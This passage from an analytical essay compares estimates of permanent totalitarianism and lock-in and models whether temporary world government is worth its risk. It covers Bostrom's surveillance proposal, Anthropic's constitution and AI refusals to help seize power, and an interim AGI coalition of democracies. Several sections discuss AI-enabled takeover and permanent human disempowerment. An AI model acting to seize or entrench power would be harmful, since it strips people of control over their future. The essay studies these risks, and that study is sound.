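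He has a more substantive doubt, which concerns competition between governments. He thinks technology could remove many causes of social change, such as ageing and natural disasters, but the threat of attack from outside is harder to remove. Even if a government completely controls its own society, another government could still attack it or force concessions by threatening to.

A decisive lead in AI, a treaty between the major powers or easily defended settlements in space might end this competition, but Karnofsky doesn't claim that any of them is likely. If competition continues, he thinks the long-run result might still be predictable. The most productive and aggressive beings could end up populating most of the galaxy, even if nobody chose that future and no dictator ruled it. He also describes a future that stays open because people deliberately protect diversity and change.

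To illustrate the stakes, he asks readers to imagine that lock-in by governments, unrestrained competition and an open future are equally likely. He doesn't present one in three as an estimate. He is far from confident in his reasoning about lock-in, and he believes most of the case for this century's importance would hold without it.

Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which supplies much of the technical argument that Karnofsky lacked. But it assumes that a dominant institution already exists, so it doesn't resolve his doubt about whether one power would ever become dominant.

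### Why the estimates can't simply be compared

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. This figure includes changes for the better, and it doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The expected variance falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the value and the odds otherwise stay the same. It falls by the same amount if the century is certain to shift the odds to about 79–21 in one direction or the other, without settling the value.

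*Beyond Existential Risk* describes lock-in this century as "reasonably likely" and at least as likely as extinction. It counts as lock-in any state, good or bad, that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The paper gives no percentage, so readers who accept the comparison but disagree about the chance of extinction could reach very different estimates of the chance of lock-in.

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, estimates a roughly four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years than today. The estimate assumes that people still exist then and largely govern themselves. Democracy has been common only recently, and he thinks automation could weaken it by making people's labour less valuable. He has said that the number isn't rigorous. It also applies to a single moment, so it is as compatible with a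 succession of short-lived dictatorships as with one permanent regime. Garfinkel doesn't assume that life would be terrible under these governments.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people in February 2026, before a conference on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question combines very different outcomes, and it isn't clear whether a world under one human dictator would count as human disempowerment. Some respondents said that disempowerment needn't be bad if human values still shaped the future.

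In the same survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover. This shows they consider the problem neglected, but not how likely they think it is. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended essays promoting this topic. An organiser replied that participants' votes soon decided which essays got attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the essays.

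| Source | Estimate | What it covers | Must it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 5% | A world totalitarian government that arises within a thousand years | No, a thousand years is enough |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.3% | A leader who gains a decisive advantage and entrenches their rule, over about a century | Yes, or at least very long-lasting |
| Forethought | About a third | Expected fall this century in the variance of the future's value | Not a probability of any event |
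| *Beyond Existential Risk* | At least as likely as extinction | Any lock-in this century, good or bad | Yes, or very nearly |
| Garfinkel | About 80% | A much smaller share of people in democracies in a thousand years, if people still govern themselves | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | About 25% | Four or more authoritarian states among the ten largest economies by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | No |
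| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | 25% | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Yes |

Even the two most similar estimates measure different things. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years averages about 0.5% per century, close to 80,000 Hours' 0.3%. But case B would satisfy Caplan's definition, and averaging makes little sense if most of the danger comes from AGI arriving in one particular century. Caplan also seems to have been thinking about other technology, since two of his conditional estimates concern genetic screening for personality.

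None of these estimates isolates the chance that a temporary world regime would become permanent. Caplan's 25% for a world with only one country comes closest, but it combines the chance that such a world turns totalitarian with the chance that the regime then lasts a thousand years.

In the renewal models, the result depends heavily on this missing number. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone takes over the world this century and tries to keep it. If the chance of failure starts at 20% and halves at each renewal, the chance of a regime that lasts a million years is 0.65%. If the chance of failure stays at 20% while the terms keep doubling, the chance of such a regime is about 0.03%. If it stays at 20% and each term lasts only ten years, the chance is effectively zero.

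## Whether temporary central control could be worth its risk

A world authority could also come to power without a coup, if people accepted it for fear of something worse. Whether they would be right to accept it depends partly on whether it would ever give up its power.

### The Strong World Government case

The example of a world government that prevents bioterrorism, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Strong World Government, is a simple version of this choice. The government cuts the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but makes civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. If a future without extinction or the government is worth 1, MacAskill and Assadi's formula splits the government's effect into two parts:

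existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The total is −0.04, so the world should refuse the government and accept the risk. Under maxipok, which is based only on the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, the world should still choose the government.

This result assumes that the 5% loss lasts forever. If the loss covers only a fraction f of the future, and all years are equally valuable, the trajectory impact is −0.05f, and the benefit equals the harm when f is one fifth. In a million-year future, the government could rule for 200,000 years before it did more harm than good. If it ruled for a thousand years, the benefit would be 200 times the harm.

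But nobody can choose a government that is certain to end. Suppose the government does no harm unless it becomes permanent. The bargain then breaks even when the chance of permanence equals the extinction risk removed, divided by the share of value that permanence would cost. With a 1% risk and a 5% loss, this is 20%. If permanence would cost half of all value, it is only 2%. Other illustrative figures give these break-even chances:

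| Extinction risk removed | Permanence costs 5% of value | Permanence costs 50% | Permanence costs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% | about 0.1% |
| 1% | 20% | 2% | about 1.1% |
| 10% | Worth it even if permanence is certain | 20% | about 11% |

If the world might fall under a permanent regime anyway, what matters is roughly how much the government adds to that chance.

The table's figures also depend on the government removing the danger rather than just postponing it. A government that suppressed dangerous biology without developing defences might leave the world as vulnerable as before. If half the risk returned when the government stepped down, the break-even points would roughly halve, to a tenth of the future in the first version and to a 10% or 1% chance of permanence in the second.

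People who care only about those now alive would see the choice differently, because the government would probably last for the rest of those people's lives whether or not it was permanent. If it made their lives 5% worse from the start, that loss would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a 1% chance of early death.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for more central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

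Nuclear weapons could have been much harder to control. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough. Physicists might have kept the secret for a while, but students would eventually have worked it out, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world.

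Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve its gravest coordination problems. People's motives also vary, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, which would mean more than 8,000 people today.

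He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, general protection would require extremely effective policing and global governance. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI alerting an officer to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would be needed to protect against dangers from states, such as a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. It could also compel states to police their own citizens, since a single country that refused could endanger everyone.

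Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work. A surveillance system like this would take years to build, and Bostrom warns that the world might have only hours or days between learning of a black ball and needing protection from it. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The world survived the Cold War without a world government, but that is weak evidence that it would survive a more dangerous technology.

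*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing. The rarity of such people makes disaster less likely, but the risk would remain serious if one person could kill billions. Halting technological development could be an alternative to mass surveillance, although stopping dangerous research everywhere might itself require a strong world authority.

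A bigger problem with using the hypothesis to justify the bargain is that Bostrom's "devastation" can fall far short of extinction. It includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Suppose a disaster destroyed all value for a century and the world then recovered completely. The loss would be 0.01% of the value of a million-year future. If permanence would eliminate half of all value, a government certain to prevent the disaster would be worth having only if its chance of becoming permanent was below 0.02%. A recoverable disaster could still justify some central control, especially if it might lead to extinction or tyranny, but it justifies much less risk than extinction does.

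Bostrom's argument also supports only the ability to prevent acts that a very large majority condemns and to settle conflicts that could devastate civilisation, which doesn't require a government with power over everything. Governments could start with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories or allowing only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA. If an authority of this kind became permanent, it would cover the whole world but control only a limited set of matters. Bostrom cautions that narrow measures would protect against only some black balls, perhaps only for a time.

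### The danger of having no rivals

Caplan thinks unification may be the greater threat. He warned on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doom could become the rationale for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. His reason, given in an earlier Econlib post, is that a totalitarian regime needs loyal successors to survive. As long as freer countries exist, it must let potential leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would not face this problem because there would be no freer countries left to learn from.

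The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also argues that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't escape them by moving, and that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would be even less able to judge a world government. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

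One reader of Caplan's earlier post argued that governments already ignore constitutional limits, and would ignore them more readily if their subjects couldn't leave. Another replied that having no rivals could make a world government safer, because despots often use a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. They added that a carefully planned federation would have no army for a despot to corrupt. This reply is unconvincing in the bioterrorism case, because a government founded to stop hidden terrorists could cite that threat to justify extraordinary powers indefinitely.

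Caplan estimates that a world with only one country would have a 25% chance of a totalitarian government that lasts at least a thousand years. Whether central control is worth that risk depends heavily on how likely such a government is to be permanent. If permanent totalitarianism would destroy 90% of all value, central control that removes a 1% extinction risk is worthwhile only if the chance of permanent totalitarianism is below 1.1%. On Caplan's estimate, it would therefore not be worthwhile if more than about 4% of those totalitarian governments never ended. If all of them ended after a thousand years, the expected loss would be tiny.

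Caplan also thinks the disasters are less likely than the people who warn of them believe. Apart from nuclear war, he wasn't convinced that any catastrophe covered in the book where his chapter appeared threatened his life more than flying did. If a world government removed only a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and permanence would destroy half of all value, the government would be worth its risk only if the chance of permanence were below two in a million. Someone who shares his view of the dangers should therefore refuse almost any such trade.

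His more general lesson from totalitarian history is that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while those that waged total war on it often starved. This is a good warning about problems that a country can survive and tackle later, but it applies less well to extinction because nobody would be left to change course.

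### Expiry dates and divided command

If people accept central control, they could give it an expiry date. MacAskill and Assadi suggest reauthorisation clauses for major international laws and treaties, particularly those on digital beings and resources in space. They also suggest a temporary ban on claiming those resources. The strictest clause would end an authority's power unless its members voted to renew it. A promise to review the arrangement would be weaker, because the authority would keep its power if the members couldn't agree.

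An expiry date doesn't help if the authority makes itself permanent before the members end the arrangement. Suppose they vote every ten years. Each time, there is a 10% chance that they end the arrangement and a 2% chance that the authority makes itself permanent; otherwise it continues for another term. The chance that it eventually becomes permanent is then 2 in 12, or about 17%. That is just below the 20% break-even point in the mild case, but far above the 2% break-even point. If the members had a 50% chance of ending the arrangement at each vote, the chance of permanence would fall to about 4%.

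The authority would have good reason to exaggerate the danger before each renewal vote. It could also use each term to secure a longer one and so reach lock-in escape velocity. A world government that had disarmed everyone else could ignore its deadline, because no one would be able to enforce it. Conversely, the members might let the arrangement lapse while the threat it was meant to contain remained.

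Another protection is to divide control among several people or institutions. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent parties and shows officials only what they need. Suppose there are five parties, each with an independent 10% chance of coming under a would-be dictator's control. If all five must agree, he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling the system. But if each party also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency, the chance that at least one blocks a necessary response is 41%. If any three of the five are enough, each of these failures has about a 0.9% chance.

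These figures depend on the parties being independent, and in a crisis they may not be. Bostrom notes that the plotters of the 1991 coup against Gorbachev at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. He sees no fundamental reason why a surveillance system couldn't be both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. Even a system kept on standby would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only need to switch it on.

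### AI that refuses to help seize power

AI systems could also refuse to help a government exceed its powers. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. According to Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Past rulers were constrained by the possibility that their soldiers and officials would refuse orders. Once AI can replace those people, refusals by AI systems could preserve that check.

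The constitution also gives great weight to being "broadly safe". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, interprets this as getting through the arrival of superintelligence by postponing the biggest decisions and maintaining pluralism in the meantime. This is nearly the opposite of the Strong World Government bargain, because the aim is to keep power divided until people are better placed to decide.

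However, the refusals cover only some models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that it applies to the company's mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. According to Abiri, Anthropic has said that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution. A would-be ruler would be especially interested in those models, and could also use a more obedient AI from another developer.

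Governments can also pressure the developer. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Abiri says US forces were still using Claude in March to help identify targets in Iran because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. He credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but stresses that the limits it defended were in its contract and that Claude's constitution played no part in the dispute.

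A developer can also change what its AI will refuse. Mowshowitz thinks it is far too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, since it will need corrections. But an easily amended constitution would also let a future owner remove the refusals. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, current models should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during this phase of development. That oversight lets people correct a faulty model, but a ruler who took it over might also be able to retrain a model that refused his orders.

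It may also be hard to tell when a concentration of power is illegitimate. A legislature could legally grant emergency powers one step at a time until nobody could take them back. An AI that refused orders too readily might obstruct a lawful response to a real emergency, while one that followed every legal order could help build a dictatorship. Abiri objects that a company now makes these judgments without democratic authority. In 2023, Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about a thousand Americans proposed principles for an AI constitution, and only about half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the company's own.

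### A temporary coalition of democracies

A world that rejects temporary central control might still end up under central power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would probably have the final say over what its AI does. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain enough advantage to disarm every other power. It might choose to share or return its power, but nobody could force it to.

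MacAskill and Hadshar think this possibility strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments under an explicitly interim arrangement. The governments would agree to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. This would let people design a lasting system later, with more thought and with help from advanced AI.

Their main concern is to avoid autocracy, and in a coalition the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian. They prefer a coalition of democracies to a project run by all countries, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up so much power. They also argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. In a survey of 24 countries,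 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

Each member would have a fixed number of votes. If votes changed with population, a country could gain control after AGI by rapidly creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, the smallest would have far too much influence. Weighting votes by population at the start avoids both problems, but the weights could become very unfair as populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

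Countries outside the coalition might fear permanent domination and respond by stealing the AI, cutting corners on safety to catch up, or attacking. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore offer them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. But such assurances seem unlikely to stay credible once the coalition is strong enough to break them. The promise to renegotiate has the same weakness, unless the members build it into the AI's goals and prevent the board from changing those goals.

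A coalition could also make world domination more likely. A single country's rivals might force it to share its AI by threatening war or cutting off its supply of chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be stronger, could include the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries able to resist. Suppose a single country's project had a 30% chance of dominating the world and, if it did, a 20% chance of becoming a permanent autocracy, for an overall risk of 6%. A coalition with a 60% chance of dominating the world would be safer only if its chance of then becoming a permanent autocracy were below 10%.

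MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly. They argue only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes each feature more desirable, and they leave open whether governments should adopt the plan, all things considered.
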